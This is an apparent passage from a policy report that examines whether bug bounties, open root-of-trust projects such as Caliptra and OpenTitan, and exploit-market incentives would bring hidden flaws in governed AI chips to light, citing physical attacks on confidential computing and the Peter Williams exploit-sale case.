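In the earlier example, freeing one chip for five years was worth about $17,200 to its owner, more than NVIDIA's highest public reward. Intel's highest reward is about equal to the value of freeing six chips. The makers didn't set these rewards to outbid owners, and they wouldn't need to if the rewards attracted enough outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities.

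Most outsiders are unlikely to profit from hardware research. AMD and Intel require participants to obtain the products themselves, and a data-centre AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. A researcher who ruins one chip while learning how it works could lose more than AMD's top reward. NVIDIA and Intel also pay nothing for flaws their own staff have already found, which they treat as duplicates. Duplicates are more likely in hardware because the maker has had a head start.

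An owner that waits to report a flaw until it has scrapped its last chip of a model may get no reward. Intel pays nothing for flaws in products it no longer supports, and AMD has a similar rule. The reward is probably too small to matter to an owner with thousands of chips, but it might have persuaded one of the owner's former engineers to report the flaw.

Engineers who still work for a dishonest owner get little help from these programmes. They may report in their own name, but need the employer's written approval to report on its behalf. AMD and Intel promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but neither promise covers research on another party's devices. An engineer who found a flaw on the employer's chips would have no protection from the employer.

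None of the published secrecy rules makes an exception for a regulator that relies on the chip's attestation. Unless a law required otherwise, a researcher who followed the rules could not warn the regulator without the maker's consent, even if the maker had decided not to fix the flaw.

AMD's secrecy rule is the strictest, and it has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 a researcher known as MrBruh reported a flaw in AMD's automatic updater that could have let an attacker on the same network run code on a user's computer. AMD closed the report as out of scope, but when MrBruh published the findings, it asked for the post to be taken down while it worked on a fix. According to TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty*, which relays reporting by Gamers Nexus, AMD then extended the secrecy rule to cover reports it had rejected. The clause was in the terms by April.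 AMD eventually fixed the flaw and credited MrBruh, but paid no bounty. The updater is unrelated to the root of trust, but under the same terms AMD could demand silence from someone who opened an AMD server and reported a physical flaw, while owing that person nothing.

### What the programmes turn up

Intel has published the most detailed results. Its bug bounty programme opened to the public in 2018 and has since paid millions of dollars to more than 350 researchers. Most outsiders who report flaws to Intel seem to use the programme. According to Tech Newsday's *Intel Launches Bug Bounty Expansion For Elite Hackers*, 97 of the 113 flaws that outsiders found in 2021 came through it.

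Intel fixed 374 flaws in 2024. SecurityWeek's summary lists 272 in software, 81 in firmware and 21 in hardware. About 53% of the total earned a bounty. In the same summary, Intel credits 96% of the flaws to its own proactive efforts, which must include the bounty programme because the two shares add up to more than 100%. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) reports that 84% of the bounty-eligible flaws were in software and the rest in firmware. That is roughly 165 software flaws and 30 firmware flaws. Intel's own researchers found all 21 hardware flaws.

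Bryant, who directs incident response at Intel, attributes this to the work being difficult and requiring specialised knowledge of how a processor is built. Anders Fogh, the technical lead of Intel's offensive research, gives further reasons in Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance*. Before manufacturing a chip, Intel uses mathematical proofs to check that the design has certain security properties. When it finds a flaw in a new design, it also looks for the same flaw in chips already on sale, and it found a significant share of the 2024 hardware flaws this way. An owner who keeps a hardware flaw secret could therefore lose that secret while the maker is designing its next model, even if no outsider is looking for the flaw.

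Outsiders may report few hardware flaws to Intel because there are few left to find, or because they have too little reason to look. Intel's figures don't show which explanation is right. The size of the reward does not seem to be decisive. By Bryant's count, outsiders have found ten hardware flaws in AMD's newest processors since early 2023 and only one in Intel's, although Intel's top reward is more than three times as large. However, Bryant is comparing Intel with its main competitor, and AMD's chips may have had more flaws.

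Intel (2026) made a similar comparison for firmware in its annual security report, using flaws that it and AMD disclosed from 2023 to 2025. AMD disclosed 85 flaws in its root-of-trust firmware, 13 of which outsiders had found. Intel disclosed 12, all of which it had found itself. The totals are not strictly comparable, because AMD's security processor does more jobs and so has more that can go wrong. Still, the AMD figures are some of the best evidence that outsiders can find flaws in a root of trust. Thirteen in three years, across a whole product range, is enough to worry an owner who relies on a firmware secret.

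NVIDIA's list of people who have reported flaws credits many independent researchers, the company's own security teams, and laboratories at large technology companies such as Tencent, ByteDance, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Microsoft and Google. Large chip owners evidently report some flaws. But the list contains only names and identification numbers, and it doesn't show which flaws those laboratories found and didn't report.

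All these counts can omit physical attacks, because a maker that considers an attack out of scope may not record it as a vulnerability. In May 2026 Bryant wrote that outsiders had found no way to break confidential computing on Intel's latest platforms. Seven months earlier, a group of academics had broken it on Intel's newest server processors, but their attack required physical access to the machine.

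### The attacks of 2025

Some cloud providers use a processor feature called confidential computing to promise that even they cannot read a customer's data. It encrypts the data even while the processor is working on it, and the customer uses attestation to check that the protection is on. NVIDIA's version for GPUs relies partly on the server's CPU.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on this feature, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with an older type of memory, and Intel acknowledged that both could expose the keys its processors use for attestation. TEE.fail, published on October 28, also worked on the current generation of Intel and AMD server processors. Its discoverers told SecurityWeek that it also broke GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's scheme trusts those processors. According to CyberInsider,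 they were able to impersonate GPUs that had passed the check.

The TEE.fail researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August. AMD thanked them in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix, because its published threat model for the feature excludes physical attacks. It gave another group of academics the same answer in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also thanked the TEE.fail team and, in its *TEE.fail* (2025), stood by its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope.

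The makers have a reasonable case for not paying for reports of physical attacks. Intel explained in 2021 that this form of memory encryption offered limited secrecy and no protection against tampering by someone with physical access, so it did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Some newer Intel processors have a stronger mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix Battering RAM. A maker that paid for such reports would often learn of flaws it couldn't repair in chips it had already sold. Most customers also face little danger, since an outsider would first have to get into a guarded data centre.

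Critics answered that the makers had excluded the attacker the feature exists to stop. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model" such protections are supposed to address. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Ars Technica that customers struggle to know what they are getting, and that those running their own servers may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope. Wombatech reproduced the article as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

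The makers' position is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, as long as the makers state the limit clearly. It is much weaker for a governed chip, because the people guarding the chip work for the attacker. A regulator that wrote this kind of attestation into an export rule would be relying on it against the kind of attacker that AMD and Intel have told customers it may not withstand.

Makers do sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their threat models. In August 2026 AMD disclosed that academics had found a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on its security processor, the root of trust. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) classed the attack as out of scope, but the company issued firmware updates as an extra precaution, the first in November 2025. AMD presumably acted because a firmware update could help, unlike with TEE.fail. That suggests makers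 might be persuaded to pay for reports of physical attacks on firmware well before they would pay for reports of attacks that only new hardware can stop.

### A maker that paid people holding the chip

Raspberry Pi, a British company best known for small, cheap computers, took the opposite approach with a chip called the RP2350. It launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret value stored inside it. The chip's protections included secure boot, and contestants could do whatever they liked to the hardware. The company explained in *Security through transparency* that it wanted to find weaknesses before customers began using the chip widely in secure products.

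Nobody claimed the prize in the first month. Raspberry Pi then doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. By then the company had received four valid entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip. The rules promised a single prize for the best attack, but the company paid each entrant in full, for a total of $80,000. A security firm that the company had separately hired found another flaw.

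Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of one of its tamper-detection circuits and the cost and difficulty of one type of laboratory attack. Two of the winning attacks had no available fix, and the company expected to address them in a later version of the chip. A verifier would badly want to know these things about a governed chip, and Raspberry Pi learned them within five months of launch.

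The time allowed may have mattered as much as the prize money. Marius Muench, one of the winners, described the work as a project of several months with many dead ends, so a one-month contest would probably have ended too soon for it, whatever the prize. The chip's low price must have helped too, since an RP2350 costs about a dollar and a contestant could afford to destroy dozens. The same contest for a data-centre GPU would attract few entrants unless the maker supplied the chips.

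Intel's Project Circuit Breaker, announced in 2022, offered invited researchers access to new and pre-release products. For the first event, Intel gave machines to 20 researchers, included physical components among the targets, and raised rewards to as much as four times the usual amount. The machines used ordinary Core i7 processors, which are far cheaper than AI chips, but the event shows that a large chip maker can provide hardware to researchers and suspend its usual exclusions.

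Attackers also learn from an open contest which weaknesses exist. When a reader of Raspberry Pi's blog raised this, chief executive Eben Upton agreed and added that the best policy may change as more devices with serious flaws come into use. This is a reason to hold a governed chip's contest before the maker has shipped many units, while the maker can still change the design and owners have few chips to attack with whatever the contestants publish.

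Raspberry Pi started a second contest in July 2025, alongside a revised version of the chip, and offered $20,000 for a practical attack on the encryption code that protects the chip's firmware. After almost six months without a winner, the company removed one of the code's defences to make the task easier, and it later moved the deadline to October 31, 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). An unclaimed prize is some evidence that an attack is hard, but only for people willing to attempt it for $20,000. An owner of 10,000 governed chips could spend several hundred times as much on the same problem and still profit.

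## Do open root-of-trust projects bring more flaws to light?

To study the root of trust in most chips, a researcher has to buy the chip and reverse-engineer it. Two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish their designs, so anyone can look for flaws without buying hardware or asking permission. That should raise *q*, the rate at which an owner loses a secret flaw, and for firmware it probably does. But people who worked for the projects or their backers found most of the documented flaws, and a hostile owner can read the same code and keep any flaws it finds secret.

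### Two published designs

OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor. It has more than 300 contributors and is maintained by lowRISC, a non-profit company founded at the University of Cambridge in 2014. The project publishes the hardware design, firmware and tests under a licence that lets anyone use them. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip maker, manufactures a version called Earl Grey, which Google uses in Chromebooks and will soon use in its data centres. Rivos has announced that it will build another version into its server processors. According to lowRISC, none of these chips are sold on the open market, so researchers can't simply order one, although they can download the design for free.

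Caliptra is closer to AI chips because makers build it into larger processors, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists GPUs among the intended targets. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, which joined CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The project publishes the specification, the circuit logic and all the firmware, including the boot code that nobody can change once the chip is made. AMD has committed to using Caliptra in its server processors, and CHIPS Alliance expects millions of copies to be in use. Although NVIDIA is a founder, the AI chips it sells today may not contain Caliptra.

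### What a finder gets

OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* promises a reply within three working days and public credit once the project has dealt with the flaw. It mentions no reward, and does not direct finders to a bounty programme at Google or any other backer. It asks them not to publish until a fix is in place and users have had time to apply it. This is only a request, whereas AMD, Intel and NVIDIA forbid participants in their programmes to publish without consent. (lowRISC also reports flaws that attackers are already using to the European authorities.)

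The policy doesn't exclude physical attacks either. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) note in *MJOLNIR* that OpenTitan and Caliptra both require their designs to include defences against such attacks. Someone who found a physical weakness could therefore expect these projects to treat it as a flaw, which the big chip makers often do not.

Caliptra issues its own security advisories. The CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of known flaws, has authorised the project to assign its own catalogue numbers. At least five flaws in Caliptra's core firmware received numbers between June and August 2026. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists severity scores for them ranging from 1.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) to 7.2 in *CVE-2026-5818* (2026).

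OpenPRoT, a related firmware project, adapted its draft policy from Caliptra's, according to OpenPRoT's *Create a security policy*. The draft offers credit but no payment. It allows an embargo of up to 90 days, with 30 for the project to write a fix and 60 for product makers to distribute it. Registered product makers can learn of a flaw before the public does.

If Caliptra's list works similarly, companies such as Google and Microsoft could be on it as makers while also owning many AI chips. They have good reasons to want most flaws fixed. But the open licence lets any company build a product on the design, including one that answers to a hostile state. OpenPRoT would check that an applicant has a publicly listed product and agrees to the embargo, but these checks would not reveal what the applicant's government might ask of it.

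Tillitis, a Swedish company, publishes everything about its TKey, a small USB security device, and also offers a bounty for flaws in it. Tillitis' *Bug Bounty Program* pays €100 to €10,000, mainly for flaws that expose secrets such as private keys. A verifier would depend on a governed chip keeping the same kind of secret from its owner. Finders must demonstrate the flaw on a real device. The programme opened in November 2023, and Tillitis' *Hall of Fame* credits one researcher, although finders can choose not to appear there. The top reward is a tenth of Intel's, so the single credit is weak evidence of how many flaws a better-funded programme would uncover.

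### A false attestation

In early August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed CVE-2026-11835, a flaw in versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of its core boot code. The flaw allowed altered firmware to run while the chip still gave verifiers a validly signed attestation that named the approved version.

NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, lists the Caliptra project's severity score of 5.6, or medium. The score is lower partly because an attacker must already control other firmware on the chip. It also counts no harm to any system beyond the vulnerable one. That may be reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own servers, but the false report harms the verifier, which is a separate system. A regulator who handled advisories in order of severity could have left this one until late.

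Neither that entry nor Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), another copy of the record, names a finder. The project reserved the catalogue number on June 9, so it probably knew of the flaw by then. The flaw had been in released code for only about four months, since the earliest affected releases that OSV lists date from February. Chips usually take a year or more to get from a finished design to a customer, so few chips on sale are likely to contain the flaw. Version 2.1.2 is unaffected, and a maker that had not yet manufactured its chips could switch to it.

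We don't know who found the flaw, so we can't attribute its early discovery to the open design. An employee could have found the same flaw in a private design at the same stage.

MacDonald and colleagues later used the flaw to test their AI scanner. With a cheaper model, the scanner found the flaw but wrongly dismissed it during a final review meant to remove false alarms. With a stronger model, it kept the finding. Maintainers need such a filter because they have limited time to read reports. A hostile owner could follow up many more of the doubtful reports.

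### Who has been looking

In 2023 Microsoft commissioned the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra. According to NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023), two consultants spent a total of 30 person-days on the review and identified 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before the report came out. This shows that a short review of an early design can find many flaws, but a maker could hire the same consultants to examine a secret design.

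The AI scanner is better evidence for openness. Its developers included a Caliptra engineer and several people then working at Google. The scanner gives AI agents a description of what a project must protect, has them search the code, and then has other agents try to refute each finding. Where possible, it reproduces the remaining flaws in simulation. Maintainers have confirmed 64 findings in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT as previously unknown security flaws.

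The 64 findings are weaknesses worth fixing, but probably far fewer would let an owner defeat a root of trust. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, and MacDonald and colleagues did not remove duplicates between scans. The other 27 findings, including eight in OpenTitan, came from single scans of five other codebases. The count also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding in the Caliptra firmware, they agreed only about half the time, mostly because they disagreed about how much a missing safeguard matters.

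The scans needed no chips. Scanning Caliptra's runtime firmware once cost between about $8 and $180 on average, depending on the model, which is a tiny fraction of the price of a data-centre AI chip. Publishing the code therefore removes much of the cost that keeps outsiders from researching AI chip firmware. The scanner is also public, and three projects use it to check proposed changes before accepting them. It examined more than 800 changes in four months.

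These scans also provide some of the first direct evidence on rediscovery by AI. MacDonald and colleagues ran one model over the same firmware five times. On average, 67% of the issues in one scan appeared in at least one of the others. They then ran three scans with each of three models and found 44 distinct issues, 36 of which appeared in only one model's scans. The matching was approximate and covered a single piece of firmware, and one model kept many more findings than the others. Still, an owner that uses the same tool and model as the maintainers can expect them to find many of its secret flaws quickly, while an owner that uses a different model may keep its flaws secret longer.

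Finding physical flaws requires a laboratory. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton to test engineering samples and production versions of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes a test that assumed a very strong attacker with physical access to the chip, which is the right assumption when the owner is hostile. The team opened up chips, took precise measurements and tried to disturb their operation with lasers.

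The work led to several hardening measures and better test tools, but the published accounts do not list the flaws or give their number. Other laboratories can reuse the tests, because OpenTitan publishes its test catalogue as well as its design. Fraunhofer became an official testing partner in June 2026. lowRISC's chief executive, Javier Orensanz Martinez, said in *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026) that transparency reaches its full potential only with "ruthless, independent testing". lowRISC supplied Fraunhofer with expertise and special test firmware, which an uninvited researcher would lack.

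Contests bring in more people, but they have a different purpose. HACK@DAC, which began in 2018 at a chip-design conference, gives teams a complete design in which the organisers have planted flaws. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) compares the first contest, which drew 54 teams, to chip makers' bounty programmes. The comparison is limited because the organisers already know about the planted flaws. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 and 2025 contests, which used a flawed version of OpenTitan. These contests train people and help them test their tools on a realistic root of trust. They may later help uncover real flaws if participants go on to examine the unmodified design.

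### What the owner learns from an open project

Many professionals seem to prefer open targets. One laboratory told Baker and colleagues that about 90% of its red-teaming (staging attacks to find weaknesses) is on open hardware. This is only one laboratory, but its work suggests that access affects what researchers choose to study.

A hostile owner gets the same access, and how much it gains depends on what it could have obtained anyway. A state might extract a closed chip's firmware or steal the source code, so publication mainly saves it time. A smaller owner with no laboratory or spies gains more, because it can cheaply run an AI scanner over the published code. Openness may therefore add many friendly readers and few new state attackers, while also letting smaller owners look for flaws.

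Open projects also reveal flaws by fixing them. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed 295 changes merged into Caliptra's code between the March 2026 release of its core firmware and late October. They identified 34 fixes for security flaws already present in that release. Only five fixed flaws with catalogue numbers, while 22 fixed security bugs without them and seven improved existing defences. Some fixes concerned unfinished features or extra safeguards and did not call for a public warning. Even so, a verifier who followed only the numbered advisories would have missed 29 flaws that an owner could have found by reading every change.

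The fixes can be easy to trace. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (Ah-kiow and Tan, 2024) found that 55% of the OpenTitan bug fixes it examined changed only one file. Ah-kiow and Tan judged that 53% of the bugs had potential security implications. A chip owner could start from these fixes, but would still have to work out which bugs mattered and whether its own chips had them.

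Projects differ in how they handle fixes before a flaw is announced. OpenPRoT's draft has developers put fixes in the public code during the embargo without mentioning that they concern security. A casual reader may miss these fixes, but an owner that has an AI model examine every change probably won't. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an open encryption library, often expect to hold back a fix until the day they announce the flaw. Mbed TLS's *Security Vulnerability Processes* explains that the fix often reveals enough for a skilled attacker to reconstruct the attack. For a root of trust, holding back the fix gives hostile owners less warning, but honest makers also have to wait for it.

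A shared design can make a single flaw more valuable. Suppose openness speeds up discovery as much as AI did in the earlier example, cutting the secret's value to $79 million. If the flaw also works on 10,000 chips the owner has from a second maker, the value rises to $158 million, more than before the cut. More companies would then have a reason to search the shared code, which could raise *q* further. The higher value is a reason for them to fund that search before they all adopt the same boot code.

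Each chip maker connects Caliptra to its own processor, and the connections can introduce flaws or change the effects of existing ones. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328*, the advisory for another 2026 flaw, the effects beyond loss of service depend on how the maker has built Caliptra into its chip. A manufacturer must also adapt the design to its own factory process, so Fraunhofer's laboratory results for Nuvoton's chip may not hold for a chip made elsewhere from the same code.

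A verifier also needs to know that the maker used the published design. Baker and colleagues want leading AI chips to use open, highly vetted designs for secure boot and tamper protection, but they list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, a state relying on a rival's chips would have to trust that the factory followed the design, even if the state had read all of it.

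## What is a root-of-trust flaw worth on the exploit market?

Someone who finds a flaw in a chip's root of trust may be able to sell it instead of reporting it. Exploit brokers buy working attacks, resell them mostly to governments, and advertise prices in the millions of dollars. Those prices are nearly all for attacks on phones and ordinary software, so they are a poor guide to what an AI chip flaw would fetch. A bounty is unlikely to match the $172 million that the owner in the earlier example gained from a secret flaw, but it only has to beat what the finder would otherwise get, which is probably a small part of that gain.

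### How a sale works

Governments buy hacking tools from private firms partly because, as Lawfare notes, many agencies lack the size, skills or focus to build their own. A researcher who doesn't know anyone at such an agency needs a middleman. DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025) examined whether the United States can acquire enough exploits to compete with China. In a Lawfare podcast about that work, DeSombre Bernsen said that middlemen sometimes sell to other middlemen, which adds markups and leaves the finder unsure who will use the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), which draws on expert interviews, reports that the role of intermediaries still confounds researchers and policymakers.

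One of the most detailed public records of actual sales is more than ten years old. It comes from the emails of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, which were leaked in 2015. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses them to reconstruct the company's dealings with exploit sellers. The company tested an exploit before paying in full, for three days in one case, and then paid in stages. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, received about half the price at once and a quarter in each of the next two months, as long as nobody had fixed the flaw. When the product's maker fixed one flaw within a month of the sale, Toropov supplied another exploit for free.

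Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for one that left the exploit free for resale. Another broker gave only a 20% discount on a non-exclusive exploit for Firefox. Fewer people know about a flaw that is sold exclusively, so the buyer is paying partly for a lower *q*, the rate at which the secret gets out.

Two months of staged payments would not protect a chip owner for long, because the schedule gives the seller no reason to keep quiet after the last instalment. At the RAND rate for software exploits, the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw is about 2% in two months and roughly even over five years. An owner buying a flaw from outside would probably want to spread the payments over several years, so that a seller who told the maker about the flaw would lose the rest.

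### What the brokers advertise

Zerodium, an American broker founded in 2015, was the first to publish a full price chart. It took down its website in January 2025, leaving only a page with an encryption key. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to competitors who offered much higher prices, especially Crowdfense, which set aside $30 million for exploits in 2024. The table lists some of the highest advertised prices.

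| Broker | Where it operates | Advertised prices, up to | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | United Arab Emirates | $7 million for iPhones; $5 million for Android phones | Still advertising |
| Operation Zero | Russia | $20 million for either kind of phone (2023); $4 million for Telegram (2025) | Under US sanctions since February |
| Advanced Security Solutions | United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan | $2 million for Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp | Apparently under the same sanctions |
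| Zerodium | United States | $2.5 million for Android phones | Closed |

SecurityWeek reported Operation Zero's phone prices, and Red Hot Cyber reported the Advanced Security Solutions offer. The US Treasury's sanctions list includes "Advance Security Solutions", which is almost certainly the same firm. The firm's founder had previously worked with Operation Zero.

These are maximum prices, and sellers often get less. The top phone prices are for complete attacks that work over a network without the target clicking on anything. In the leaked emails, one broker cut the price of a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000 during negotiations, and Hacking Team still doesn't seem to have bought it.

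TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects prices that Crowdfense and Zerodium published for exploits against phones, desktop software, network equipment and business servers. It has no entry for AI accelerators, server firmware or flaws in the code that starts a machine. The closest entry is Crowdfense's $500,000 for escaping a hypervisor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared server. An owner already controls the hypervisor, so they would gain nothing from that attack. One broker in the Hacking Team emails offered an exploit for a driver connected with the start-up firmware on ASUS computers, but that exploit gave an ordinary user more privileges on the machine, which an owner already has.

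A missing entry is only weak evidence that nobody is buying, because TrendAI's tables are incomplete and Crowdfense lists some products without prices. Some buyers surely want flaws in start-up code, since spyware is more useful if it survives a restart, and Zerodium's highest price was for an Android attack that could survive one. But brokers' customers mostly want to spy on other people's devices. An attack that requires taking apart a server in a guarded building is of little use to them, though it might be worth a lot to the company that owns the server.

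An owner also needs a broker less than a spy agency does, because it can hire people to attack its own chips. Hacking Team eventually took this approach with software. It believed that established sellers were buying most of their exploits from researchers and passing on the cost, so in 2014 it went to a conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly. It signed a one-year contract with Eugene Ching, paying him about $60,000, plus about $20,000 for delivering a working Windows exploit. The total was less than the $95,000 the broker had wanted for a similar exploit, and Hacking Team could also tell Ching what to work on next.

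A large owner's demand for root-of-trust flaws would show up in salaries and laboratory contracts, which nobody publishes. Smaller owners, such as smugglers, are more likely to need a broker. If licensing made governed chips common, brokers might start advertising for flaws in them, which would be a useful warning to chipmakers.

### The finder's price

A finder who cares only about money will report a flaw to the maker if

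B > A + pL

where *B* is the bounty, *A* is what the finder would get by selling the flaw or keeping quiet, *p* is the chance of being punished for reporting it, and *L* is the cost of that punishment. The owner's gain isn't in the formula. It matters only if the owner passes some of it on to the finder, which would raise *A*.

Suppose an engineer employed by the owner earns $300,000 a year and expects a $50,000 bonus for a successful attack on the chip. The engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that reporting the flaw would get them fired, which would lose them three years' pay. To make up for the bonus and the risk of being fired, a bounty would have to exceed $320,000. That is more than three times the highest reward any big chip maker advertises, but only about 0.2% of what the owner would lose.

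The owner could respond by paying its staff more to keep quiet. If ten people know about the flaw and the maker offers $1 million, the owner might have to promise each of them about that much. The total of $10 million would still leave most of the flaw's $172 million value. Matching the bounty would cost the owner more than the flaw is worth only if the bounty exceeded $17.2 million. The maker would have to pay only once, but a rich owner with a small, well-paid team could probably keep its secret. An owner that can threaten its staff could keep the secret for less.

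Of the people who might find such a flaw, an independent researcher is the easiest to attract with a bounty. Nobody employs the researcher to keep the flaw secret, and selling it is risky. The brokers don't advertise a price for it, so the researcher would have to ask around, and everyone they asked would learn that the flaw exists. Some buyers may also be frauds. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) reports that two convicted felons run IRIS C2, a company that advertises million-dollar payouts for exploits.

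Selling has become legally riskier too. The US Treasury alleges that Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, withheld flaws from the makers of the affected products and marketed exploits to customers outside NATO (Hansen, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*). The sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing with the listed firms (Baker McKenzie, *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, 2026), so an American researcher who sells to Operation Zero for its high prices now risks prosecution.

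Getting independent researchers to look for flaws at all is the harder problem. Suppose a physical attack takes half a year of work, worth $100,000, and ruins three chips that cost $30,000 each. If the chance of success is one in four, a researcher needs a reward of $760,000 to break even on average. If the maker lends the chips, the break-even reward falls to $400,000. Searching published firmware with an AI model costs far less, so today's rewards might be enough for firmware flaws if the makers' rules covered them.

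Contractors are harder to persuade with a bounty. A laboratory that an owner hires to attack its chips depends on repeat business, and other clients would avoid a laboratory known for reporting what it found. If it expects to earn $1.2 million in profit from the owner over the next three years, a $100,000 bounty won't persuade it to report a flaw. Contracts can also limit a contractor's other work. Ching's contract prohibited competing with Hacking Team or poaching its customers for three years. A contractor may also know other owners who would pay for the same flaw, which raises *A* further. A large bounty might interest a contractor whose work for the owner has ended, or a contractor's employee acting alone.

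The owner's engineer is the most valuable finder to reach, because this person may know about flaws that no outsider has found. The engineer is also the most exposed, because if the maker fixes a flaw that only a few people knew about, the owner will suspect one of them. The suspicion is weaker if outsiders often find flaws in the same part of the chip, since the maker could have heard from one of them. A bounty that attracts more independent researchers therefore also gives insiders some cover. No plausible payment would be enough for an engineer who risks prison or harm to relatives.

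### The case of Peter Williams

The case of Peter Williams is good evidence that a well-paid insider will sell a secret for much less than it is worth to the employer. Williams, an Australian, became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the United States and its allies. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million.

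Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On February 24, 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Treasury confirmed the same day that the buyer was Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. In May the court ordered Williams to pay his former employers another $10 million, bringing total restitution to $11.3 million. According to Zero Day, prosecutors had wanted $35 million.

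The $35 million estimate came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much to Trenchant. If he was right, he agreed to sell all eight for about a ninth of the value of those two. His estimate may have been too high, and Trenchant's own account of its losses is under seal. Even so, the contracts came to only about a third of the $11.3 million that the court settled on.

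Williams didn't need the money in any ordinary sense. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the period, including over $775,000 in 2024, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He sold the first tool for about $240,000, less than half his average yearly pay. In letters to the court, he and his family described depression, burnout and financial pressure. Prosecutors pointed to the cars, jewellery and holidays he had bought. His lawyer said he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm, which suggests he had some scruples but found a way to justify the sales to himself.

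Loyalty and fear of the law did not stop him either. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and many of his friends came from that world. He signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025, when he already knew the FBI was investigating the thefts. By then Trenchant had dismissed another employee, who says colleagues told him the company suspected him of stealing exploits. An engineer thinking of reporting an employer's secret flaw would have to consider that the employer might punish the wrong person.

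Advertised prices also seem to have mattered. Prosecutors say Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market. In September 2023 the firm announced higher prices for phone exploits, and that December it agreed to pay him $2 million for one tool, which was consistent with the public offer, according to the court papers. Williams had been selling for well over a year by then, so the announcement can't have prompted him to start. Still, a chip maker that wanted to reach insiders would have reason to advertise a specific, large sum.

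The case is weaker evidence that an insider would accept a maker's bounty. Williams sold under a false name for cryptocurrency, to a buyer who also wanted the flaws to stay secret. A maker has to check a finder's identity against sanctions lists before paying. It would then fix the flaw if it could, and the fix might alert the finder's employer. Williams is also known only because he was caught, and court records do not include people who refused such offers or accepted them without being caught.

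### Could larger bounties backfire?

Larger rewards might draw engineers away from the makers' own security teams, which can remove flaws before a chip exists. Researchers do change their work for money. Toropov had reported dozens of flaws to bounty programmes since 2011, but the reports fell off steeply in late 2013, about when the sales to Hacking Team began. Tsyrklevich suggests the drop may mark the start of Toropov's secret sales. Ching left a job for the exploit trade. But in both cases the money came from a buyer of secret exploits, and a higher bounty would have given them a reason to report flaws instead.

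A rough calculation suggests that the loss of staff would be modest. If AMD had paid $1 million for each of the 13 root-of-trust firmware flaws that outsiders found in three years, it would have spent about $4.3 million a year, enough to pay 14 engineers $300,000 each. Higher rewards would presumably bring more reports and more people. The field is so small that a maker would notice the loss of even a few experts. But AMD and Intel already exclude recent staff from their programmes, so an engineer could not resign and immediately claim rewards.

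A larger bounty could also push up what brokers pay, because a seller who can get $1 million from the maker has no reason to accept less from anyone else. Little evidence suggests that this has driven phone prices. Google's largest Android reward as of 2022 was $605,000, about an eighth of Crowdfense's current Android price, and brokers have given other reasons for raising their offers. Operation Zero cited high demand. According to SecurityWeek, Zerodium said it raised its top price for some hypervisor attacks from $200,000 to $500,000 because it wanted more researchers to examine that software.

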